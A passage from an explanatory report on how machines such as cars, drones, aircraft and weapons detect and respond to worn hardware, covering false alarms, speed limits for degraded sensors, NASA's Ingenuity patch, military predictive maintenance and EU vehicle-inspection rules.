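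The true false-alarm rate was even higher than the official one. The programme counted a false alarm only when a maintainer signed off a work order stating that the problem did not occur, but maintenance supervisors could cancel a code they recognised as false without opening a work order. Each cancellation saved the unit some time but removed evidence that the monitor needed fixing.

Technicians also remove many parts in which the workshop then finds nothing wrong, an outcome known as "no fault found". Published estimates for aircraft electronics vary widely with the equipment and with how each workshop classifies its results, but they commonly fall between about a fifth and a half of removed units.

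Not all these removals are false alarms. Some faults appear only in flight, when the part is cold or vibrating. The sensor that engineers first removed from the Lion Air aircraft had a wiring break that came and went with temperature, and a part like that can pass a test in a warm workshop. In other cases the alarm was right but the technician removed the wrong part, because the fault was in a connector or cable. If the workshop returns an intermittently faulty part to service, the part may end up on another aircraft, and the next crew may trust it because it has just passed a test.

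### Why most alarms can be false

Even a monitor much more accurate than FIPER raises mostly false alarms if degradation is rare. Suppose 1% of missions involve degraded hardware, and a monitor catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. In 10,000 missions:

| Hardware | Missions | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Sound | 9,900 | 495 | 9,405 |
| Total | 10,000 | 590 | 9,410 |

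Of the 590 alarms, 95 (about 16%) are real. The monitor is still informative, because an alarm raises the probability of degradation from 1% to 16%, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to about 0.05%.

Catching more of the degraded missions would barely raise the share of alarms that are real, which would reach only 17% even if the monitor caught all 100. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% instead would raise that share to 49%. Engineers who want crews to trust an alarm should therefore usually work on false alarms first, as long as this doesn't make the monitor miss many more real cases.

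It can also help if the operator runs a second test after every alarm. Suppose this test is just as accurate as the first and its errors are independent. Both tests would flag about 90 of the 95 real cases and 25 of the 495 false ones, so 78% of the remaining alarms would be real. However, the two tests together would miss ten degraded missions instead of five. The second test adds little if the same thing causes errors in both, such as a heavy parcel that makes a healthy motor look weak.

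The share of real alarms also depends on the fleet's condition. If 30% of missions involve degraded hardware, 89% of the same monitor's alarms are real. An operator who tries a monitor on new machines could reject it for its false alarms, even though it would work well a few years later.

### How crews come to ignore alarms

If five in six alarms are false, a crew that ignores an alarm will usually be right to do so. In a 1995 laboratory experiment, the psychologist James Bliss and two colleagues found that most participants responded to about the same share of alarms as they expected to be genuine. A crew that did this with the monitor above would investigate about 16% of its alarms. If the crew couldn't tell real alarms from false ones, it would act on only about 15 of the 100 degraded missions, even though the monitor detected 95.

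Repeated false alarms teach technicians to reset a system instead of investigating the warning. A technician who has replaced three healthy cameras because of the same fault code will probably reset the system the fourth time. Resetting can also clear the warning for a while, which makes it look as if nothing was wrong. DOT&E warned that poor diagnostics on the F-35 could desensitise maintainers to real faults.

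Organisations also silence alarms for all their users. In 1997, Korean Air flight 801 hit a hill while approaching Guam, and 228 people died. Controllers there had a system to warn them when an aircraft was too low, but the US Federal Aviation Administration had deliberately restricted it because of nuisance warnings. US investigators listed the restriction among the contributing factors. An operator could make the same decision about a monitor that keeps grounding healthy drones, although the Guam case did not involve wear.

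A yellow message without a chime is less irritating than a red one with sound, so drivers may tolerate it for longer, but they may also miss it. It is not publicly known whether Tesla changed its alert to make it less irritating. Designers can limit this trade-off by matching the alert to the urgency, with a loud alert for a blinded camera at motorway speed and an entry on the next service list for a slightly worn propeller.

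### Measuring a monitor

A single accuracy figure is not enough to judge a monitor. A useful evaluation reports at least four things:

- **Detection delay against time to harm.** The delay matters only in relation to how soon the degradation could cause an accident.
- **Missed cases.** The evaluation should give these separately for each kind and severity of degradation, with the number of cases tested.
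- **False alarms per operating hour.** This is what a crew experiences, and it allows comparison between monitors that check at different rates.
- **Conditions the monitor cannot recognise.** Operators need to know these so that they can check for them in another way.

Some faults can cause harm much sooner than others. In the Virginia Tech tests, one car took 15 minutes to report its blocked radar. That delay would be negligible for a battery that ages over months, but a car might need emergency braking many times in 15 minutes.

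In fog, a one-second delay in a monitor's alert can determine whether a driver stops in time. Suppose a car can see only 60 metres ahead, its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react to an alert, and the car then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. If the monitor raises the alert as soon as a stopped car comes into view, the driver can stop in time from about 20 metres a second (45 mph). If the alert comes one second later, the highest safe speed falls to about 16 metres a second (37 mph). At 30 metres a second, braking alone takes 64 metres, so even an instant alert is too late. The monitor would have to detect the fog itself and have the car slow down before any obstacle appears.

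An average delay doesn't show how often warnings come too late. If half the alerts come after half a second and half after 3.5 seconds, the average is two seconds, but a driver who needs the alert within one second gets it only half the time. The share of cases in which the warning left enough time to respond is a more useful figure.

A detection rate measured on only a few cases is imprecise. If a monitor catches 19 of 20 damaged cameras, its observed rate is 95%, but the true rate could plausibly be as low as 75%. Pooling different kinds of damage can also hide a monitor's failure to detect one of them. A monitor that catches all 95 muddy lenses in a test but none of the five misaligned cameras still scores 95%.

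A low false-alarm rate per image can still mean many false alarms an hour, because a monitor checks so many images. The counts of correct and false detections that NHTSA has requested from Tesla will therefore be most informative if Tesla also explains how many detections it takes to alert the driver.

The list of unrecognised conditions can include only those that someone has thought to test. Developers know which conditions they designed for, so people outside the team are more likely to find others. To test for wear, these outside testers could start with parts that technicians have removed from old machines, including scratched covers, slipped brackets and sensors that a workshop returned as fault-free.

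## What should the system and its maintainers do once degradation is found?

When a monitor or technician finds a worn part, the operator has six main options: recalibrate the part, compensate for it in software, restrict what the machine does, hand control to a person, stop the machine, or carry on and accept the risk. Replacing the part is often better, but a car on a motorway or a drone in flight has to do something else first.

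### What each response requires

Recalibration works only if the error stays the same afterwards. If a camera has settled half a degree to the left, a technician can measure the new angle, enter it and expect it to hold. But if the camera turned because a screw is loose, the new measurement will soon be wrong too, so the technician has to know the cause of the error as well as its size. On Guam, technicians correctly calibrated a B-2 bomber's sensors while they were damp, but the correction became wrong when the sensors dried.

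Compensation means working around the impaired part, for example by subtracting a bias or relying more on another sensor. Some robots have adaptive controllers that change the commands they send to a weak joint. For compensation to work, the software has to attribute the error to the right part, and the machine needs enough spare capability. Stronger commands make up for a weak motor only until it reaches its maximum torque, and driving it harder may wear it out sooner.

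Engineers can often restrict a machine's speed, range or tasks without knowing why it has degraded. They do need to know the most capability it could have lost, and they need tests that show how it behaves after that loss. A car that detects obstacles only 50 metres ahead should slow down whether the cause is a scratched window or an ageing laser.

Handing over control requires a person who is ready to take it. A UN regulation on driver assistance, published on EUR-Lex, makes drivers responsible at all times and requires them to monitor the system constantly. Under UN Regulation 157, by contrast, the lane-keeping system has primary control of the car while it is active, according to the text on MarkLines, an automotive information site. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the car normally waits at least ten seconds before it begins to stop by itself. At 130 km/h it travels about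 360 metres in that time, so the request has to come while the sensors can still support ten more seconds of driving. The driver also needs displays that don't depend on the faulty sensor.

A system can stop safely only if its brakes and steering work and its sensors can find a suitable place to stop. Carrying on requires estimating how fast the part is getting worse and what would happen if it failed before the end of the trip. A warehouse robot with a slightly worn wheel, for example, can reasonably finish its shift. Whoever accepts the risk should set a date for the repair, or the machine may run in that condition for years.

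### A speed limit for a halved detection range

For a car with a shortened detection range, the stopping-distance formula gives a speed limit. A car travelling at speed *v* takes a time *t* to confirm an obstacle and then brakes at a deceleration *a*. To stop within its detection range *R*, it needs

*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) ≤ *R*.

The highest speed that satisfies this is

*v* = √(*a*²*t*² + 2*aR*) − *at*.

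The car in the earlier braking example needs half a second to confirm an obstacle and brakes at 7 metres per second squared. With a detection range of 100 metres, its highest safe speed is √(12.25 + 1,400) − 3.5, or 34 metres a second (76 mph). If wear halves the range to 50 metres, the highest safe speed falls to √(12.25 + 700) − 3.5, or 23 metres a second (52 mph).

Halving the range lowers the limit by only about a third, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. If the car kept driving at 76 mph despite the loss, it would still be going about 59 mph when it reached a stopped car.

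The limit is lower on a wet road, where the car might brake at only 4 metres per second squared:

| Detection range | Limit on a dry road | Limit on a wet road |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 76 mph | 59 mph |
| 75 m | 65 mph | 51 mph |
| 50 m | 52 mph | 40 mph |
| 25 m | 35 mph | 27 mph |

The range in the formula should be the range at which the sensor detects the hardest-to-detect object the car has to stop for. If the same worn sensor detects a pedestrian in dark clothes at only 30 metres, the dry limit on a road with pedestrians is 39 mph. If the self-monitor can only narrow the range to between 40 and 60 metres, the car should use 40, which gives a limit of 46 mph. The formula also assumes a stationary obstacle, so it doesn't protect against a car coming the other way.

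UN negotiators considered this kind of rule in 2021. Their talks on Regulation 157 covered strategies to reduce speed when detection range or braking is impaired, according to a meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle regulations. The regulation originally limited automated lane keeping to 60 km/h. In June 2022 the UN forum adopted an amendment raising the maximum to 130 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022). The car in the example needs 28 metres to stop from 60 km/h on a dry road and 111 metres from 130 km/h, so a worn sensor that was good enough under the old limit may be far too weak under the new one.

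### Repairing a helicopter on Mars with software

When nobody can reach a machine to repair it, compensating for the fault may be the only way to keep it working. NASA's Ingenuity, a small helicopter that landed on Mars in 2021, was designed for a short series of test flights in spring. In its first winter, dust and short days left it with too little power to stay warm overnight, and its electronics cooled to about −80 °C. NASA's *Keeping Our Sense of Direction* reports that a routine preflight check in 2022 showed that the helicopter's inclinometer had stopped working.

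The inclinometer contained two accelerometers that measured the direction of gravity before take-off. The navigation software used this measurement to work out how far the helicopter was tilted on the ground. The software didn't use the inclinometer in flight, but it couldn't start properly without it.

Ingenuity's inertial measurement unit (IMU) also contained accelerometers. They were less accurate for measuring tilt at rest, but the team judged them good enough for a safe take-off. Engineers sent a software patch that intercepted the dead sensor's meaningless data and substituted IMU data in the same format, so the rest of the navigation software could run unchanged. After the patch, Ingenuity flew 179 metres on its 29th flight, according to Space Explored's *Ingenuity makes flight 29 after fixing a dead sensor* (2022).

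The team could respond quickly because it had written the patch before the helicopter reached Mars, in case this sensor failed. The team also knew which part had failed and which could replace it. A drifting inclinometer would have been harder to deal with, since its data would have looked valid.

The patch also left the helicopter without a backup for measuring tilt. A bias in the IMU's accelerometers would now affect both the starting tilt and the estimates in flight, with no inclinometer to check them against. Gravity on Mars is 38% of Earth's, so the same accelerometer bias causes a tilt error about 2.6 times as large as on Earth. Software can't replace every part, and Ingenuity stopped flying in January 2024 after it damaged its rotor blades on its 72nd flight.

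### Continuous adaptation or fixed modes?

Chin and colleagues want a machine to adjust its plans continuously as its hardware ages. As the health scores for power, sensing, memory and computing fell, the software would switch to simpler models, plan less far ahead, and prioritize the tasks that deliver the most value for the resources they use. It would also ration the machine's remaining life. For example, a satellite might run its processor less during the hottest part of each orbit. Near the end of that life, the machine would shut down everything but a few essential functions.

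A system can switch between a few degraded modes that engineers have tested in advance, with a person approving each switch, instead of continuously adjusting its plans to its current condition. Suppose a delivery drone can fly a 10-kilometre route on a new battery, and its range falls in proportion to the battery's capacity. The operator allows routes of up to 9 kilometres with at least 90% of the capacity and up to 7 kilometres with at least 70%, and grounds the drone below that. A drone at 88% is then limited to 7 kilometres, although continuous planning would let it fly 8.8.

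But continuous planning depends more on an accurate estimate. If the battery really holds 78%, the continuous planner sends the drone on an 8.8-kilometre route with enough charge for 7.8. In the fixed mode, the drone completes its 7-kilometre route. Fixed modes don't give this protection near a threshold, since a battery estimated at 71% that really holds 61% would also fall short. Both methods need an allowance for errors in the estimate.

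Fixed modes are much easier to test. Engineers can fly the two routes with batteries at 90% and 70% and know how the drone performs at each limit. In Chin and colleagues' design, four health scores affect the plan together. Dividing each score into only ten levels would still give 10,000 combinations to test.

The evidence for continuous planning is thin, because the paper's simulations mainly show what goes wrong when software ignores ageing, not that continuous planning works better than a few well-chosen modes. Chin and colleagues acknowledge that such a system could make important choices that its designers neither anticipated nor authorised. They call for auditable rules for changing modes, fail-safe defaults, and human confirmation in high-stakes cases.

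These conditions make their proposal closer to the alternative than it first appears. They describe the adaptation as continuous, but their design also has three operating states: normal operation, conservation and gradual withdrawal. A system could use health estimates to choose among tasks within a tested mode that limits its speed and range.

A machine may not have time to wait for human approval. Ingenuity was sitting on the ground, so its team could spend days on the patch. An underwater vehicle may be out of contact when its battery weakens, so people have to approve its options before it leaves. A sensible rule is to let the machine enter a more restricted mode by itself but require a person to lift the restriction. This also prevents it from switching back and forth when its health estimate hovers around a threshold. The rule fails where the more restricted mode is itself dangerous.

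### When stopping is dangerous

When a drone detects a fault in flight, it can hover, which uses up its battery, or land. Suppose a motor bearing begins to fail when home is six minutes away, a field is one minute away, and a school playground is directly below. The field is probably the best choice, but only if the operator surveyed it and stored its position before the flight. The drone also needs to identify which part is failing, because it shouldn't rely on a drifted height sensor to land.

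A car that stops in a live motorway lane relies on other drivers to see it in time. Whether it should drive on instead depends on how impaired it is and how far it has to go. Suppose, with invented figures, that a degraded car driving slowly has a one in 100,000 chance of a serious crash per kilometre. If the next exit is three kilometres away, driving there carries a risk of about three in 100,000. If waiting 20 minutes in the lane for recovery carries a risk of one in 10,000, driving on carries about a third of the risk of stopping. If the damage makes driving ten times more dangerous, the risk of driving to the exit rises to about three in 10,000, and stopping is safer.

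The 2022 amendment to Regulation 157 added provisions on changing lanes and on the minimal-risk manoeuvre, in which the car brings itself to a stop. Reaching the hard shoulder requires sensors that can detect traffic behind and beside the car. If one of those sensors is damaged, the only safe option may be to stop slowly in the car's own lane with the hazard lights on. A speed restriction can also become dangerous, so a car limited to 40 mph among traffic at 70 should leave the motorway at the next exit.

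### Degraded weapons in combat

The military argument for keeping a degraded weapon running is that people can also die when a weapon stops working. At Dhahran in 1991, 28 soldiers died when a Patriot battery didn't fire at an incoming missile. A battery that had shut itself down because of a worn part would have left them just as unprotected. If a worn radar lowers the chance of an interception from 90% to 60%, a commander under attack will reasonably want to keep it running. An automatic shutdown would also give the enemy an easy way to disable a weapon, for instance by obscuring its camera with smoke.

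There are two reasons to withdraw the functions that select or engage targets first. A mistaken attack can't be undone, and wear can affect identification before detection. By the Johnson criteria, a rule of thumb from US Army research in the 1950s, an observer needs about six times as much detail to identify a target as to detect it. Suppose a camera detects vehicles at 6 kilometres and identifies them at 1 kilometre. If scratches halve its resolution, these ranges fall to about 3 kilometres and 500 metres. At 800 metres, the weapon can still detect vehicles but can no longer reliably distinguish an ambulance from a troop carrier. The criteria describe human observers, but software also needs more detail to classify an object than to detect it.

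Withdrawing these functions need not disable the whole weapon. It can still navigate, observe and send pictures, and a person may be able to aim it, as soldiers do with the Army's remotely operated gun mount. But that person may be looking through the same scratched camera, and needs to be told how far away a target can still be identified with it. Similarly, under the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, a system that can't complete an engagement within the limits its commander and operator intended must end the engagement or seek further input from the operator.

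The case for continuing is strong against an incoming ballistic missile, which is recognisable by its speed and path and may leave only seconds to respond. It is weaker against vehicles and people, which are harder to identify and where a short delay is more often acceptable. Missile defence systems can also misidentify targets. In 2003 a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as a missile and shot it down, killing both crew members, although wear played no known part. Before deployment, commanders and engineers can decide and test the order in which functions are withdrawn, so that a crew under fire doesn't have to work it out.

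### Maintenance triggered by condition

Restrictions and workarounds should last only until a technician can repair the machine. Under condition-based maintenance, technicians replace a part when measurements show that it has worn to a set level, whatever its age. Suppose a drone's propellers must be replaced once they have lost 5% of their thrust. At an ordinary site they lose 0.05% per flight hour and last 100 hours, while at a sandy site they wear twice as fast and last 50. If technicians replaced every set after 80 hours, they would waste a fifth of the propellers' life at the ordinary site and let those at the sandy site exceed the limit for 30 hours.

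The trigger for ordering a part has to allow for delivery time. At the ordinary site, ordering new propellers when the loss reaches 4% leaves 20 flight hours for them to arrive. If delivery takes 60 flight hours, the operator has to order at 2%. Predictive maintenance forecasts when each part will reach its limit, so operators can order parts and book technicians in advance.

### Has predictive maintenance worked in military fleets?

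The US armed forces have tried predictive maintenance for more than 20 years, but there is little evidence of its overall effect. The Pentagon issued an interim policy in 2002 and told the services in 2007 to begin wherever feasible and beneficial. In a 2022 review for GAO, Maurer found that the services had pilot programmes on some weapon systems but did not regularly replace parts based on forecasts.

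Installing sensors proved easier than acting on their data. The Army began predictive maintenance on the Apache, a crewed attack helicopter, in 2005 and extended it to all its aircraft in 2012. Airforce Technology reports that, by GAO's count, predictive maintenance covered every Apache and Black Hawk, and 65% of Chinooks had the sensors.

Army and Navy officials gave GAO examples in which predictive maintenance may have prevented accidents on the Apache helicopter and the F/A-18 fighter. They acknowledged that these examples came from limited experience, and the services generally had no measures of the results. Such examples are also hard to interpret because when a technician removes a part based on a forecast, nobody finds out whether it would have failed. Inspecting the removed parts would help, as would comparing units that act on the forecasts with similar units that don't.

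GAO made 16 recommendations. By January 2026 the services had implemented nine of them, mostly by putting someone in charge and writing plans. Six of the seven still open are for the Army, Marine Corps and Air Force to set measurable goals or monitor results. The Navy has gone furthest, and now tracks maintenance hours per flight hour and mean time between failures on selected systems, with a dashboard for the results. The Army said its measures might be ready in 2027.

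*Pentagon Using AI to Address Weapon System Readiness Challenges* (Luckenbaugh, 2026) reports that mission-capable rates have fallen while the Pentagon has turned to AI to improve readiness. The rates can't show whether AI has helped, because they might have fallen further without it. Parts and trained staff are also in short supply, and predicting failures doesn't fix either shortage. If software gives a month's warning that a fuel tank will fail and a new tank takes eight months to arrive, the vehicle will still be out of action for seven months. The services have begun to let units order parts before the old ones break, which is necessary for the forecasts to be of much use.

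### Checks before return to service

A repair can introduce a new error, so technicians should check for one afterwards, using different equipment from the repair. In the Lion Air case, the instrument that probably biased the sensor's calibration could also have hidden the bias in the final test. Technicians should record the measured values, not just "passed", so that the next technician has something to compare with. A short supervised trial can then catch problems that appear only when the whole machine is running. Ingenuity's team planned such checks of the patched software before the helicopter flew.

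Many self-monitors learn a new baseline after a repair, and if the repair was bad, the monitor will treat the error as normal. Before the monitor learns the new baseline, technicians should compare the new readings with factory values or readings from healthy machines of the same type.

Repairs to a car's windscreen, bumper or suspension can change where its sensors point. To recalibrate a camera, a garage typically places a patterned board at a set position in front of the car, and software works out the camera's angle from the image. If the board is three metres away and 2.6 centimetres too far to one side, the calibration is wrong by half a degree, but the software may still report success. Checking the result against an object 30 metres away would show an error of 26 centimetres, which is easier to notice.

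Calibration can't undo every bad repair. A garage can correct the angle of a radar behind a badly filled bumper, but it has to replace the bumper to recover the lost signal.

### Europe's inspection rules

Periodic inspections could catch what garages and owners miss, and the European Union plans to extend them to driver assistance. On 2 December 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and national governments reached a provisional deal, announced in the Council of the EU's *Roadworthiness package* (2026). It adds checks of systems such as adaptive cruise control and automatic emergency braking, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter controls on odometer fraud and modern car systems inspections* (2026). AusztriaHirek.hu's *Szigorodik az uniós műszaki vizsga szabályozása* (2026) reports that it also covers lane-keeping assistance. Parliament and the Council must still formally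 adopt the deal. Countries will then have three years to write it into national law, so some may not start these checks before 2030.

Inspections may miss the kinds of wear that matter most. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which sets out the governments' negotiating position, prescribes a visual inspection and, where possible, a reading of data from the car's electronic interface. A car fails the emergency braking check if parts are missing or damaged, the software version is wrong, the system reports a fault, or sensors are "obviously misaligned". An inspector can't see a half-degree sensor misalignment, and the car may not report it.

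The entry for steering assistance, which also covers cars that keep their lane under Regulation 157, doesn't mention misalignment. The position's general section allows inspectors to activate a safety system and measure its performance with external equipment. That wording remains in a Council of the EU comparison of negotiating texts from June 2026. But the entries for emergency braking and steering assistance don't prescribe such a test or set a minimum detection range. The final text may differ.

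Electronic checks also depend on data from manufacturers. The European Commission proposed that manufacturers provide the necessary technical information free of charge (Gullentops and Hausner, 2026, *Roadworthiness package*). The carmakers' association asked for lighter data-sharing requirements and doubted that the extra bureaucracy would make roads safer. HGV Ireland reported that the road transport industry welcomed the governments' decision to shorten the list of new electronic items.

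The Commission also wanted annual inspections for cars more than ten years old, but governments objected to the cost for owners. The deal keeps the minimum at one inspection every two years, although countries may require more. A camera knocked out of line at a random time between inspections goes unchecked for a year on average, compared with six months under annual inspections.

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, called the deal the bare minimum in *EU drops annual checks for older cars in vehicle inspection deal* (2026). In May it had argued in *Roadworthiness vote a missed opportunity for EU road safety* (2026) that annual inspections of older cars could prevent about 74 deaths a year in the 11 countries that don't yet require them. That estimate covers defects of all kinds, so it doesn't show how many deaths better sensor checks would prevent.

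National authorities may also require a safety assessment after a major accident. This would catch some displaced sensors, but the assessment is unlikely to be required when a cracked windscreen is replaced or a bumper is repainted after a parking knock.

### Records and reports

Each machine needs a record of its parts' serial numbers and calibration values, its software version and its past alarms. Parts need their own records too, because they move between machines, as the Lion Air angle-of-attack sensor did.

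The EU deal creates a record of this kind for mileage. Authorities will have to store odometer readings in national databases, countries may let garages contribute, and buyers of used cars can ask for the history. Adding the date and result of each sensor calibration would let a buyer or inspector see if a car had a new windscreen but no calibration afterwards. Countries may also use inspections to check whether owners have had safety recall work done, which would help manufacturers' corrections reach older cars.

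Maintainers also have to send information from the field back to the developer. A useful report includes how long the part had been in use and under what conditions, what the monitor indicated, and what the technician found. It should also include the time the system spent in degraded modes, which availability figures leave out.

Technicians should also report alarms for which they found no fault. Sending some of the parts that triggered these alarms back to the developer for testing would help show whether the monitor is too sensitive or the workshop test missed a real fault.
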